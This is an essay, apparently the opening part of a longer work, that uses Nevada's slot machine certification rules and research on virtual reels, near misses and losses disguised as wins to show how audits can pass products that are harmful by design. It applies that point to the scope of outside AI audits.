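# What slot machine certification shows about the scope of AI audits

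## What certification means, and what slot machine laboratories test

A slot machine is a gambling device that takes a stake, picks an outcome at random and pays prizes from a fixed schedule. Players cannot see how it picks. A dishonest casino could rig the draw, and a careless maker could ship a machine that pays less than it should under its own rules. Regulators in many countries therefore require an independent laboratory to test each model before the public plays it. If the model meets the regulator's technical rules, the laboratory certifies it. One of the best known laboratories is Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), an American company that works for regulators and makers around the world.

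Outside assessors have begun to do similar work in artificial intelligence. They examine AI models, and sometimes the companies that build them, on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that the industry should borrow quickly from fields with longer experience.

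The gambling industry has decades of experience with outside testing, and its laboratories are accredited and closely supervised. Yet people still lose more than they can afford on slot machines that work exactly as their makers intended. This raises the question of whether outside auditors could test an AI product honestly, skillfully and accurately, and still miss what is wrong with it.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, accreditation

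People use these four words loosely, and the differences decide what a reader may conclude from a certificate.

An audit is an independent assessment of a product or organisation against stated criteria, made so that others can rely on it. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define it similarly in *Can AI be Auditable?*, but they also use the word for checks by a company's own staff. They call these internal audits and say that outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent.

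Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. A company that runs its own model through a coding test has evaluated the model but not audited it. They use "verification" for confirming that one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit in their sense combines verification with evaluation.

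Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product meets a named standard. The international standard for vocabulary in this field is ISO/IEC 17000:2020, and the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reprints its wording in a glossary. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines the term as "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment". Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that a product or body has demonstrably fulfilled specified requirements. A note to that entry adds that the statement does not by itself amount to a contractual or legal guarantee. A certifier compares a product only with requirements that somebody has already written down, so a product can fall short in ways those requirements don't cover and still keep its certificate.

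Gaia-X's *Accreditation* defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An accredited laboratory has shown that it can run its tests properly, but accreditation does not establish whether they are the right tests.

### The five parts of scope

The scope of an audit consists of the object examined, the property tested, the criterion, the method and the time. If any of these changes, the word "audited" means something different. In an audit of a program that ranks job applicants, the object might be the ranking model alone or the whole hiring process around it. The property might be accuracy, or the rates at which the program selects men and women. The criterion is the line between pass and fail, such as a limit on how far those rates may differ. For the method, the auditor could analyse past decisions or feed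 in invented applicants. The time is the date or period for which the result holds.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for cases in which someone examines a simplified or partial thing, such as one component in isolation, and treats the result as enough to judge the whole. A component test, meaning a test of one separable part or property of a product, can easily lead to this error. Brundage and colleagues also worry that an AI audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users change their habits.

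### The parties

Certification usually involves five parties. A lawmaker requires a check, and a standard-setter writes the criteria. The maker builds the product and submits it to a laboratory or audit firm, which tests it. The user relies on the result, often without seeing it.

In Nevada, which has the best-known casino industry in the United States, the Nevada Revised Statutes (2022) direct the Nevada Gaming Commission to provide for the registration of independent laboratories and to let the Nevada Gaming Control Board use them. The Commission adopts the regulations, chiefly *Regulation 14* (2026). The Board's Chair publishes more detailed technical standards under that regulation, and the Board's staff review the machines.

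The Nevada Gaming Commission lets a licensed manufacturer or a large casino propose a new standard or file an objection to one that the Chair has proposed, and the Commission must consider the objection. Players may comment, like any other interested party, but have no right to object. Under GLI's certification scheme (GLI, 2026), only a company that submits a product can appeal against a certification decision, so players cannot appeal either.

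### How Nevada approves a slot machine

Nevada rewrote much of its rulebook in 2026. The Commission amended Regulation 14 in February. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Adoption of Technical Standard 1* (2026), a notice to the industry, brought a new Technical Standard 1 into effect on 13 March. The new standard replaced the old Standards 1, 2 and 4, a separate document of definitions, and the Board's policies on mobile gaming systems. The approval process described below comes from the Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), with details from Regulation 14.

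The maker, which must hold a state licence, develops the machine and takes it to a registered laboratory. GLI's *Submit New Software* lists what the maker hands over, including the complete source code, all percentage calculations, the paytables (the schedules of prizes), the listings of symbols on each reel, and a program for testing the random number generator. The laboratory then works through test documents that the Board has already approved. If the machine passes, the laboratory signs a statement, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of its knowledge and belief the product meets Nevada's law, regulations and technical standards.

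Next the maker applies to the Board. It pays a deposit of at least $13,000 against a review that costs $200 an hour, and it submits a report explaining how the machine complies with each rule, a technical description, images of the screens and the mathematics of every paytable. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Updated Submission Standards and Forms* (2026), the application for a new machine no longer needs to include source code or software images, and the maker cites the laboratory's certificate by number without attaching it. The state therefore relies more on the laboratory than before.

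The Chair may then allow or require a field test, in which a casino offers the machine to real players for up to 180 days. The Board does not require one if a comparable regulator has already approved the machine and at least ten of them have been in public use in that regulator's jurisdiction for 30 days. A field test would be a good opportunity to measure how a machine affects its players, but Regulation 14 does not require anyone to do so.

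After its review, the Board's laboratory sends the maker a report explaining how the machine operates. The Nevada Gaming Commission forbids the laboratory to say in the report whether the state should approve the machine. The maker has 15 business days to certify the explanation as correct or amend it. The Chair then approves or refuses the machine, or passes the decision to the full Board and the Commission. In most cases the Chair now decides alone. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Nevada Gaming Commission Regulation 14* (2025) traces this power to a 2025 statute.

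Many slot machines that a player would call new are new themes on a platform that Nevada has already approved. The Nevada Gaming Control Board typically treats these as modifications. The laboratory still has to certify them, but the standard process for modifications doesn't include a field test.

The maker or the casino operator pays for all this, including the laboratory's work, and negotiates the laboratory's fee without the state's involvement. This gives the laboratory a reason to please the companies it assesses, and the Nevada Gaming Commission has adopted safeguards. A laboratory must be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It may not have a financial interest in any maker or take part in designing games. Staff who join from a maker may not test the products they worked on there for a year. The Board has access to the premises at all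 times. Customers can choose their laboratory, but they have little room to shop for an easier test because the Board controls the test.

As a safeguard, a laboratory may sell consulting to makers only if the advice does not even hint at how to design a game. A side effect is that the people who understand these games best have no mandate to say how a maker might build a less harmful one. They have a small opportunity to do so, because the Commission lets a laboratory add to its results any other information about the testing that it thinks the Board should consider.

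### Randomness, payback, authentication and display

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) contains the detailed rules, and Technical Standard 1 covers the machines themselves. Every outcome starts with a random number generator (RNG), the hardware or software that supplies the unpredictable numbers used to determine the game's result. The Board requires the random selection process to meet "95 percent confidence limits" on a chi-squared test for goodness of fit. The tester records a long run of outcomes and compares how often each one occurred with how often it was expected. For each outcome, the tester squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by the expected count, then adds up the results. The process fails if the total exceeds the level that a sound process would stay below in 95 runs out of 100.

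In symbols, with O for the observed count of each outcome and E for the expected count:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If a reel has ten equally likely stops, the tester expects each to come up 1,000 times in 10,000 spins. If five stops come up 1,030 times each and the other five 970 times each, every stop contributes 30²/1,000, or 0.9, and the total is 9. The limit for ten outcomes is about 16.9, so the reel passes. With counts of 1,050 and 950, the total is 25 and the reel fails. A sound process will also fail about one run in twenty by chance. This is presumably why a machine with a hardware generator, which must keep testing its last 10,000 outcomes, shuts down only after two failures in a row.

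The expected counts in that sum come from the maker. In Regulation 14, the Commission defines randomness as unpredictability and absence of pattern among events "that have definite probabilities of occurrence", but it lets the maker choose the probabilities. If the maker gives a jackpot symbol one chance in 5,000, a tester applying the formula to that symbol expects it about once in 5,000 draws. One chance in 50,000 would also pass if the symbol appeared at about that rate.

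The Board's other rules for the generator deal mostly with prediction and interference. Software generators in machines approved from 1 January 2027 must be cryptographically secure, which means, among other things, that someone who learns the generator's internal state cannot exploit it. They must also pass a recognised set of further randomness tests.

The payback percentage is the share of money staked that a machine returns to players in the long run. To calculate it, the maker multiplies each prize by its probability, adds up the products and divides by the stake. The Nevada Gaming Commission sets the minimum at 75 percent and applies it to every wager available on the machine, so a high percentage on one wager cannot offset a percentage below the minimum on another. Someone who stakes $1 a spin for 600 spins should expect to lose about $150 at the minimum and $30 at 95 percent.

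Two games can both pay back 90 percent on average and still give players very different results over an evening. With $1 bets, one game could return $1.80 on every second spin, and the other could return $900 on one spin in a thousand.

Authentication checks whether the machine on the casino floor is running the program that the laboratory tested. The machine computes a hash of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with the hash of the approved version. Under Technical Standard 1, the machine must do this whenever someone switches it on, resets it or opens its door, and it must not run a control program whose hash does not match.

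The last group of rules concerns what the player sees. The Commission requires each machine to display the rules of play, the price of a bet, the amounts it pays on winning bets, the outcome and several other items "in an accurate and non-misleading manner". The list does not include the payback percentage. The Nevada Gaming Control Board has more specific rules, under which a machine may not describe a prize as "Due" or "Ready to Hit". Any symbol shown on a reel must be available for selection, unless the rules or mode of the game specify otherwise. After a player picks one of several boxes, the machine may not reveal a losing result that the player had no chance of picking. The odds of the top advertised prize must appear only if they are longer than 100 million to one.

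Set out by the five parts of scope, the four tests look like this.

| Test | Object | Property | Criterion | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Random selection process | Outcomes occur at their set probabilities | 95 percent confidence limits | Chi-squared test | Before approval, and during play for hardware generators |
| Payback | Each wager in the game | Long-run share of stakes returned | At least 75 percent | Calculation and simulation | Before approval |
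| Authentication | Installed software | Identity with the approved version | Matching fingerprint | Hash comparison | At each start, reset or door opening |
| Display | Rules, prizes and outcomes on screen | Accuracy | Accurate and not misleading | Comparison of screens and payouts with the game rules | Before approval |

Most entries under "time" read "before approval", which is typical of the trade. Under GLI's scheme, the laboratory tests one or more samples, certifies the type and does no surveillance of the product afterward. In Nevada, a maker that learns of a breach must report it to the Board within three business days, and a laboratory must report any material problem it finds in a product it has certified.

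### Conformity to specification

Slot machine laboratories test much more than the random number generator. According to GLI's *How Casino Games are Tested*, its engineers test the memory that preserves credits in a power cut, the meters that record bets and payouts, and the function that lets a casino replay recent games to settle a dispute. They also test each game separately. They build their own simulation from the source code, mathematical documents and game rules, then run it for billions of games, far more than the real machine will ever play. They force rare results, such as jackpots and bonus rounds, to check that the machine pays the amounts stated in its rules.

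This work also covers the mapping, the step that turns a random number into symbols on the reels. If the software assigned too few numbers to the winning symbols, the game would pay back too little even with a perfect generator. A laboratory that tested only the generator would miss this error, but GLI's simulation should catch it because the simulated payback would be wrong.

The laboratory judges a slot machine's simulated results against the maker's own figures. GLI says the simulation is meant to verify that the return to players "matches the intended design" and meets the jurisdiction's minimum. Above that minimum, the laboratory tests for conformity to specification, meaning that the product does what its maker's documents say, whether or not that is good for users. Nevada's rules for machines that involve skill apply the same standard to machines in use in casinos. Every 10,000 games,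 the machine must compare its actual payback with the theoretical figure from the maker's design, and it must shut down if the gap exceeds 4 percentage points in three consecutive comparisons.

Laboratories mostly do not judge whether the mathematics is good for players. Nevada does have a few rules that protect players from particular designs, such as a ban on automatic betting that is switched on by default. But neither Regulation 14 nor Technical Standard 1 contains a test of how much players lose in an hour, how long they stay or how hard they find it to stop. Laboratories check a virtual reel (a hidden list of stops that sets the true odds) or a high rate of near misses (losing results that look close to a win) in the same way as the rest of the mathematics.

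A defender of the system would reply that a testing laboratory's job is to say whether a machine matches its documents, which it can do with authority, and that it has no special standing to say what people should be free to play. This is reasonable, but it leaves questions about the design to someone else, which in Nevada would be the Chair, the Board or the Commission.

### Where the text draws the line

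The Nevada Gaming Commission sets some of the limits of scope through the definitions in Regulation 14. It defines a "control program" as software that affects the result of a wager by determining win or loss. This includes random number generation, the mapping of numbers to symbols, the payment of wins, accounting and more. The definition excludes software for the "artistic attributes of a game", including graphics, sound and animation that provide entertainment, unless the player needs those elements to understand the game or its outcome.

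A maker needs prior written approval to modify an approved machine, but the definition of a modification also excludes changes to artistic graphics or sound. A maker could therefore alter the music that accompanies a win without asking for that approval. For online gambling systems, the Nevada Gaming Control Board lists graphical changes to the user interface among updates that have no regulatory impact. The maker may deploy these updates immediately after notifying the Board, and the laboratory's certificate must follow within 180 days.

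The exclusion is only partial. The Board asks to see images of the reels, prize tables and help screens before it approves a new machine, and the ban on misleading displays applies to anything that conveys the rules or the outcome. Technical Standard 1 also extends authentication to graphics, but this only confirms that a file is a genuine copy of the approved one. Certification does not cover how sound and animation affect a player who fully understands the game, which is a large omission because slot machines depend so heavily on lights and noise for their appeal.

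Regulation 14 also includes the sentence "Approval of a gaming device does not constitute certification of the device's safety." This may well refer only to physical hazards, because the Nevada Gaming Control Board's Technical Standard 1 uses the heading "Safety" for a rule that a machine must not present a physical, mechanical, electrical or fire hazard. Regulation 14 does not define "safety", so the sentence could also be a wider admission that approved machines may be bad for the people who play them, but that reading is too uncertain to base an argument on.

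The preceding subsection matters more. It requires the Chair, or the Board and Commission, to consider whether approving a machine is consistent with the state's public policy when they decide on final approval. The Chair may also revoke an approval if a machine could damage that policy. On its face, this power extends well beyond the laboratory's checklist. An official who thought a design predatory would have at least an argument for refusing it, even if the laboratory had found no faults.

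### The argument to test

The case for seeing AI audits in the light of slot machine certification comes down to five claims.

1. A product can pass its tests and still be harmful by design.
2. The scope of an audit tends to follow what is easy to verify.
3. AI products can carry harm that lies outside that scope.
4. The certificate then makes the design look acceptable.
5. A better audit mandate, meaning a legal rule that requires an audit and fixes what it must cover, would prevent this.

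A harmful design is a choice about how the whole product works that predictably hurts users even when every part functions correctly. Nevada's rules could allow a slot machine with such a design, because hardly any of the tests would stop it. The rules alone don't show that any particular machine is harmful, which would require evidence about players.

Nevada's rules give mixed evidence on whether regulators favor requirements that are easy to verify. Two competent laboratories should agree on a chi-squared total, a payback percentage or a hash. They may disagree on whether a game is "non-misleading", but the Commission requires that too. The choice of tests may also depend more on what the regulator cares about than on what it finds easy to check, since a state that taxes gambling revenue wants accurate meters and casinos want protection from cheats.

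The claim about AI depends on the idea of a system-level objective, which is what a company builds or trains the whole product to bring about, such as time spent or user approval. An auditor could test each part of an AI product without examining that objective, but an audit doesn't have to leave it out. Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks they want auditors to cover.

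GLI writes that products associated with its certification mark gain "additional credibility and prestige". It requires customers to keep their claims within the scope of the certification and bars them from putting the mark on a product or its packaging, so players may never see the mark. If certification makes a harmful design look acceptable, it may reassure casino operators and officials more than players.

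The claim about a better mandate could be false even if the claims before it are true. Auditors need a criterion, so someone would have to describe a harmful objective precisely enough for a laboratory to test for it. Nevada's officials must already consider public policy before they approve a machine, but Regulation 14 gives the laboratories no test for whether a design violates that policy.

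## Slot machine payout designs that pass the tests

A product can pass its tests and still be harmful by design if the tests cannot stop the design and the design hurts players. Checking the first condition is mostly arithmetic, while the second requires evidence about players. Three features of slot machines are worth checking against both conditions: virtual reels, near misses that makers create by arranging the stops on those reels, and losses disguised as wins.

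### Virtual reels

On an old mechanical slot machine, the reels that players watched also set the odds. Three reels with 22 stops each give 22 × 22 × 22, or 10,648, possible results. A jackpot that needs one particular stop on every reel will come up about once in 10,648 spins, so the casino cannot offer a prize larger than the bets from that many spins can cover. A maker could lengthen the odds by adding stops or reels, but players could see the change and thought their chances were worse on bigger machines.

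Inge Telnaes, an inventor in Reno, Nevada, patented a way around this limit in *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator* (Telnaes, 1984). The random number generator picks from a list of numbers that is longer than the number of stops on the reel. Each number stands for one physical stop, some stops have several numbers, and the machine halts the reel at the stop that matches the chosen number. The list is the virtual reel, and the physical reel only displays the result. In Telnaes's example, the physical reel has 22 stops, two of them cherries, which suggests a 9.1 percent chance of a cherry. The virtual reel has 44 stops, three of them cherries, so the real chance is 6.8 percent.

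Telnaes stated the commercial purpose openly. He thought players' impressions of a machine might influence them more than published odds, so he considered it important to build one "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has", within the law. He also listed more ordinary advantages, such as resistance to tampering and a single set of parts for every model.

*Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) gives a more lopsided example. The most valuable symbol on one reel, the Double 7, fills 2 of the 22 visible stops (9.1 percent) but only 2 of the 64 virtual stops (3.1 percent). If all three reels had this layout, a player who counted the symbols would put the chance of three Double 7s at 1 in 1,331. The real chance would be 1 in 32,768, about 25 times smaller.

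The usual defense of virtual reels is that they make bigger jackpots possible. Harrigan checked this against the design documents of seven games, whose jackpot odds ranged from 1 in 8,192 to 1 in 15.5 million. In the four games for which he had the jackpot size, it was at most 1,000 credits on a one-coin bet. A machine with only 10,648 possible results could easily fund jackpots of that size. A maker could still reply that a rarer jackpot leaves more money for smaller prizes, which some players prefer.

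### Clustering and the random number test

Many reel machines show three stops of each reel in a window, with the middle stop on the payline, where symbols must match to win. Makers can make a jackpot symbol appear often just above or below the payline by assigning many stops on a virtual reel to the blanks on either side of the symbol, a technique known as clustering.

Harrigan works through part of a virtual reel from a real slot machine. The reel has 72 stops. The jackpot symbol has one, and the blanks directly above and below it have five each. The jackpot symbol therefore lands on the payline on one spin in 72. On ten spins in 72, the reel stops at one of those blanks, and the player sees the jackpot symbol one step away from the payline. If each blank had a single virtual stop, this would happen on only two spins in 72.

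The random number test gives the same result for both layouts if the 72,000 draws are the same. Its chi-squared total depends only on how often each number from 1 to 72 comes up, regardless of which symbols the maker has assigned to the numbers. The expected counts for the two layouts are as follows.

| In 72,000 spins | One blank stop on each side | Five blank stops on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Each number drawn | 1,000 | 1,000 |
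| Jackpot symbol on the payline | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below | 2,000 | 10,000 |

A more thorough tester who counted symbols on the payline instead of raw numbers would not detect clustered blanks either. If the maker gives a symbol n of the 72 virtual stops, the tester expects it N × n/72 times in N draws. To cluster the blanks, the maker moves eight blank stops from elsewhere on the reel to positions beside the jackpot symbol. The reel still has the same number of each symbol, including blanks, so no expected count changes.

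The payback percentage doesn't change either. On a three-reel game of this kind, the chance of any winning combination is the product of the three symbols' numbers of virtual stops divided by 72³, wherever the blanks are. (In a game that also paid on the lines above and below, the arrangement would affect the payback.) The maker hides nothing from the laboratory, which receives the listing of symbols on each reel. But the laboratory uses the listing to check that the software follows it.

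The number of stops behind a jackpot symbol, however, does affect the payback. If the maker of the 64-stop reel gave the Double 7 six stops instead of two, the game would pay back more, and the laboratory's calculation would reflect that. Either version could pass if its payback matched the maker's documents and exceeded the legal minimum.

The remaining rule, that displays must not mislead, could prohibit clustering if regulators interpreted it that way. Rival makers made this argument to Nevada's regulators at the beginning.

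### The 1983 hearing

In 1983 a company called Elsinore asked the Nevada Gaming Control Board to approve machines with virtual reels. It had already been running 44 of them for almost three months at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. These were nickel machines made by Summit, with 88 virtual stops on each reel. Harrigan reconstructs the hearing from the transcript. Elsinore's president, Bob Maxey, said that virtual reels let him offer nickel players a $2,500 jackpot, and that video slot machines already worked without the limits of physical reels.

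Three competitors raised concerns. Colin Foster of Casino Electronics told the Board that he had sent his mother-in-law to the machine with the $2,500 jackpot because he thought the makers had made a mistake. Although he called himself a sophisticated player, he had not known what the machine was doing. He felt cheated and wanted his money back.

Bally's Nevada distributor conceded in a letter that there was probably nothing wrong electronically "in terms of the machine being random and maintaining a theoretical percentage". But it said that if a reel showed four sevens and played as if it had one, the player was "being visually misled". Raymond Pike, the lawyer for International Game Technology (IGT), objected to what he called phantom symbols, meaning jackpot symbols that appear above or below the payline more often than they should. "I think it is false advertising," he said.

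These companies had an obvious interest in slowing down a rival, and their objections depended on what the Board allowed. Bally's distributor said that Bally would design such machines if the Board approved the idea, and perhaps sell them if the market demanded. Pike said that IGT would certainly want to offer phantom symbols if the Board allowed them, because they would give it a competitive advantage without affecting the random selection on the payline. He was in effect describing a design that would pass the random number test.

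The Board approved the machines unanimously. One member, Hyte, said there might be "a perception problem, not necessarily a deception problem". He took comfort from testimony that the Summit machines showed jackpot symbols around the payline in roughly the same proportion as an ordinary 22-stop reel. He also argued that video machines already on the market were worse in this respect. He opposed labeling machines with their odds "as long as we can control it in the approval process by regulation".

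Hyte was right that a virtual reel produces extra near misses only if the maker arranges the blanks to create them. But the restraint that reassured him was specific to one company's machines, and Nevada did not make it a general rule. According to Harrigan, the state's regulations still neither banned nor mentioned virtual reels or near misses made by clustering as late as 2006.

### The Universal case

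The question came up again in 1988, when Nevada took action against Universal, a Japanese-owned slot machine maker. Universal's machines first determined whether the player had won. If the player had lost, the software picked a losing display from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. A player might see two sevens and a blank far more often than chance would produce.

The Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 against the feature. The order covered nearly 10 percent of the state's 122,000 slot machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Universal had until the end of the year to alter the machines, and casinos could keep using them in the meantime.

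During the hearings, the rest of the industry admitted to a milder version of the same practice. Pike, speaking for IGT, acknowledged "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline, along with lights, bells and "loud toots", but insisted that "we haven't toyed with the pay line". Universal's lawyer, Frank Schreck, thought the distinction was poor and replied, "Whether you are two or three months pregnant, you are pregnant." One commissioner, Lewis, said that the state's laboratory staff had found near misses in nearly every machine in every casino in Nevada, and he hoped the Commission would not tinker with them.

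Ed Allen, the head of the state's gaming laboratory, gave the best reason for treating the two methods differently. He thought a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting the jackpot symbols on the payline over many spins. Universal's substitute displays made this impossible. Clustering still allows it, because each symbol lands on the payline exactly as often as its virtual stops determine. The player would have to ignore everything above and below the line, though, and few people play slot machines this way.

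The Board's lawyer gave a weaker reason, that makers had to deviate from the usual criteria to change the probability of a jackpot. Harrigan shows that she was mistaken. Makers need a virtual reel to create long jackpot odds, but they do not need to put the blanks beside the jackpot symbol.

After the case, Nevada banned any "variable secondary decision which affects the result shown to the player". Under this procedural rule, the software may not choose a different losing display once the RNG has determined the outcome. Harrigan (2008) writes in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics* that the 1989 ruling made Universal's algorithms unacceptable but still allowed makers to produce near misses above and below the payline through the virtual reel.

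A laboratory can check the ban by reading source code. A limit on near misses would have been just as easy to check, since anyone with the reel listing can count the blanks. Nevada's regulators understood clustering, heard it described as misleading and decided to allow it, so difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why they left this harmful-looking feature alone.

### Losses disguised as wins

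Modern video slot machines let a player place separate small bets on many paylines at once, some of which zigzag across the screen. If a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines and a single line pays 8 credits, the player has lost 12 credits. The machine still highlights the matching symbols, counts up the 8 credits and plays its winning sounds, whereas it goes quiet after a spin that returns nothing.

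Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues named these outcomes in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (2010). They obtained the design documents of the game Lucky Larry's Lobstermania through a freedom of information request and analysed all 259,440,000 of its possible outcomes. The share of each kind of outcome depends heavily on how many lines a player bets on.

| Lines played | Real wins (at least the stake returned) | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
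|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

When a player bets on all 15 lines, the machine signals a win on about one spin in three, but the player loses money on more than half of those spins. On-screen messages encourage players to bet on every line.

The usual tests do not detect this design. The random numbers can be perfect. Betting on many lines at once doesn't change the average payback. If every line returns 90 percent, a player who stakes 20 credits can expect 18 back whether the bets go on one spin or twenty. The "win" box correctly shows how many credits the machine paid, and another box correctly shows the total bet, but the player has to subtract one from the other to see the loss. The celebration is mostly sound and animation, which Nevada excludes from its definition of a control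 program.

Game designers understood the effect. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, who later wrote *Addiction by Design* (2012), interviewed people who made slot machines, and Dixon and colleagues quote two of them. Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming told her that the player's perception is "that you're winning all the time, when you're really not". He described a player who keeps putting in 25 and getting only 15 back. Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss". Two interviews cannot establish what the whole industry intended, but they suggest that the effect was not an accident.

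### What players believe about their wins

In the 2010 experiment, Dixon and colleagues recruited 46 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who had not played slot machines in a casino in the past year. Each student played a real Lobstermania machine for two 15-minute sessions, always betting the maximum of $3.75 a spin. The researchers supplied the money and offered a $10 fee plus up to $20 more, depending on the results. They measured the time between heartbeats and skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly.

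Among the 40 students with usable skin measurements, skin responses to disguised losses were about as large as those to real wins, and both were larger than responses to ordinary losses. But among the 39 students with usable heart measurements, only real wins slowed the heart noticeably, so the students' physical responses to disguised losses and real wins were not identical.

Later researchers took the more direct approach of asking people how often they had won. In *Misinterpreting 'winning' in multiline slot machine games*, Jensen, Dixon and colleagues (2013) had 47 novices play 200 spins on a real machine and then estimate how many times they had won. Those who had experienced more disguised losses gave higher estimates.

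Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, then tested 96 experienced gamblers on a realistic simulator. They recruited most of them at the entrance to a slot machine venue in Ontario. Everyone played 200 spins with sound and 200 without. Both blocks contained the same 28 real wins, 28 disguised losses and 144 ordinary losses, in opposite orders. Players then estimated, for each block, how many times they had won more than they wagered. The average estimate was 33 without sound and 36 with it.

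Players overestimated their wins even in silence, when they still saw the winning animations. Sound raised the overestimate by about three wins, a modest effect. The researchers switched the sound on and off for real wins and disguised losses together, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from the disguised losses alone. Of the 91 players who stated a preference, 66 preferred the block with sound.

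Other experiments changed the sound of the disguised losses themselves. Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, had people play a simulator on which disguised losses came with either the usual positive sound or a negative one. With the negative sound, players' pauses before the next spin looked more like their pauses after ordinary losses and less like those after wins. A manufacturer could make the same change without changing the odds.

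Barton, Yazdani and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, reviewed 51 experimental and observational studies of the two features. They found five studies in which players exposed to disguised losses overestimated their wins. The skin conductance results were less consistent, since one later experiment by Dixon's group did not find the response. The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Nine of the eleven studies of disguised losses took place in Canada, and Harrigan, who did much of that work, co-wrote the review. Still, the finding that players overestimate their wins is simple, has been repeated, and matches what the designers told Schüll.

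### Longer play

A player can miscount their wins without playing any longer, so researchers have to measure players' behavior to find out whether these features keep people playing.

The idea that near misses prolong play goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot encourages another bet and costs the owner nothing. Researchers usually test this by letting people win for a while, then secretly stopping all wins and counting how many more bets they make. Two such experiments became the standard evidence, but Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found problems with both.

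Kassinove and Schare showed three groups of players near misses on 15, 30 or 45 percent of spins. After the wins stopped, the groups averaged about 6, 10 and 7 further bets, respectively. The 30 percent group looks more persistent, but results varied so widely within each group that a few players who bet many more times could have raised its average. Côté and colleagues gave players 12 near misses and 9 wins in 48 games, then stopped the wins for everyone and kept the near misses for one group. That group played longer, but every win in the first phase had come immediately after a near miss. The players had learned that a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning the next game, which is not true of a real slot machine.

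Attempts to repeat these results have had little success. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments in 2006 and concluded that the effect was "either terribly elusive or overstated" as a way of prolonging play. But Harrigan notes that participants played for points instead of money, and that in two of the experiments they won 40 percent of the time, far more often than on a real machine.

Pisklak and colleagues then tried a cleaner design, first with pigeons and then with students. They recruited 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play for a chance to win 40 cents. After 300 plays, the researchers replaced the wins with either near misses or equally common losses that looked less like wins. Among the 178 students who continued to this stage, the type of loss made no significant difference to how long they played. Neither pigeon experiment showed a significant effect.

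In a further pigeon experiment, the birds learned to peck at a signal for food, so the signal clearly meant something to them, but it did not keep them responding once the food stopped. This suggests that the standard method may miss a real reinforcing effect, and it weakens the negative results as well as the positive ones.

Barton and colleagues had read the earlier literature more favorably and concluded that near misses motivate people to continue. Nine studies in their review reported an effect on the wish to play or on persistence. The behavioral results were evenly split between three studies that found longer sessions and three that found no effect on the number of bets. The three positive studies included those by Kassinove and Schare and by Côté and colleagues.

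The most recent replications support a near-miss effect, though on different measures. In *The near-miss effect in online slot machine gambling*, Palmer, Ferrari and Clark (2024) preregistered their hypotheses and ran a series of online experiments with between 148 and 172 participants each. Compared with an ordinary loss, a near miss made people more eager to continue, quicker to start the next spin and inclined to bet more on it. Someone who bets faster and higher will lose more money even if the session gets no longer. But FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a replication database, records a preregistered scratch card experiment by Stange and Dixon in which near misses increased the urge to gamble but not the rate of buying more cards.

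These experiments are also limited evidence about clustering, because most of them tested near misses on the payline, such as two matching symbols followed by a third that doesn't match. Clustering puts the jackpot symbol above or below the payline, so Harrigan had to infer its effect from the payline studies.

*An empirical real-world study of losses disguised as wins* (2016) analysed 2,035,339 bets that 8,636 people made on one randomly chosen day. Players were more likely to bet again after a disguised loss than after an ordinary loss, and more likely still after a real win. The sample size and the use of real money make this the best evidence that losses disguised as wins extend play. However, the study is observational, and a disguised loss returns part of the stake. An ordinary loss may leave a player with no credits to bet again, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with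 the machine's celebration.

Graydon, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Gambling despite financial loss*, randomly assigned 132 experienced gamblers to games with few, a moderate number of, or many disguised losses. After 100 spins, the players entered a losing streak without knowing it, and the researchers measured how long they kept playing. Those at higher risk of gambling problems played longest after the game with a moderate number of disguised losses. Players without problems played longest after the game with few, the opposite of what a simple theory would predict. The higher-risk group had only 24 people across the three games, so its result needs to be replicated before a regulator could base a limit on it.

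### Gambling disorder

Gambling disorder is a diagnosis for people who keep gambling despite serious damage to their lives. To show that a design feature causes the disorder, researchers would need to follow people who played with and without the feature for months or years and compare how many developed the disorder. The experiments described above lasted a few hundred spins at most.

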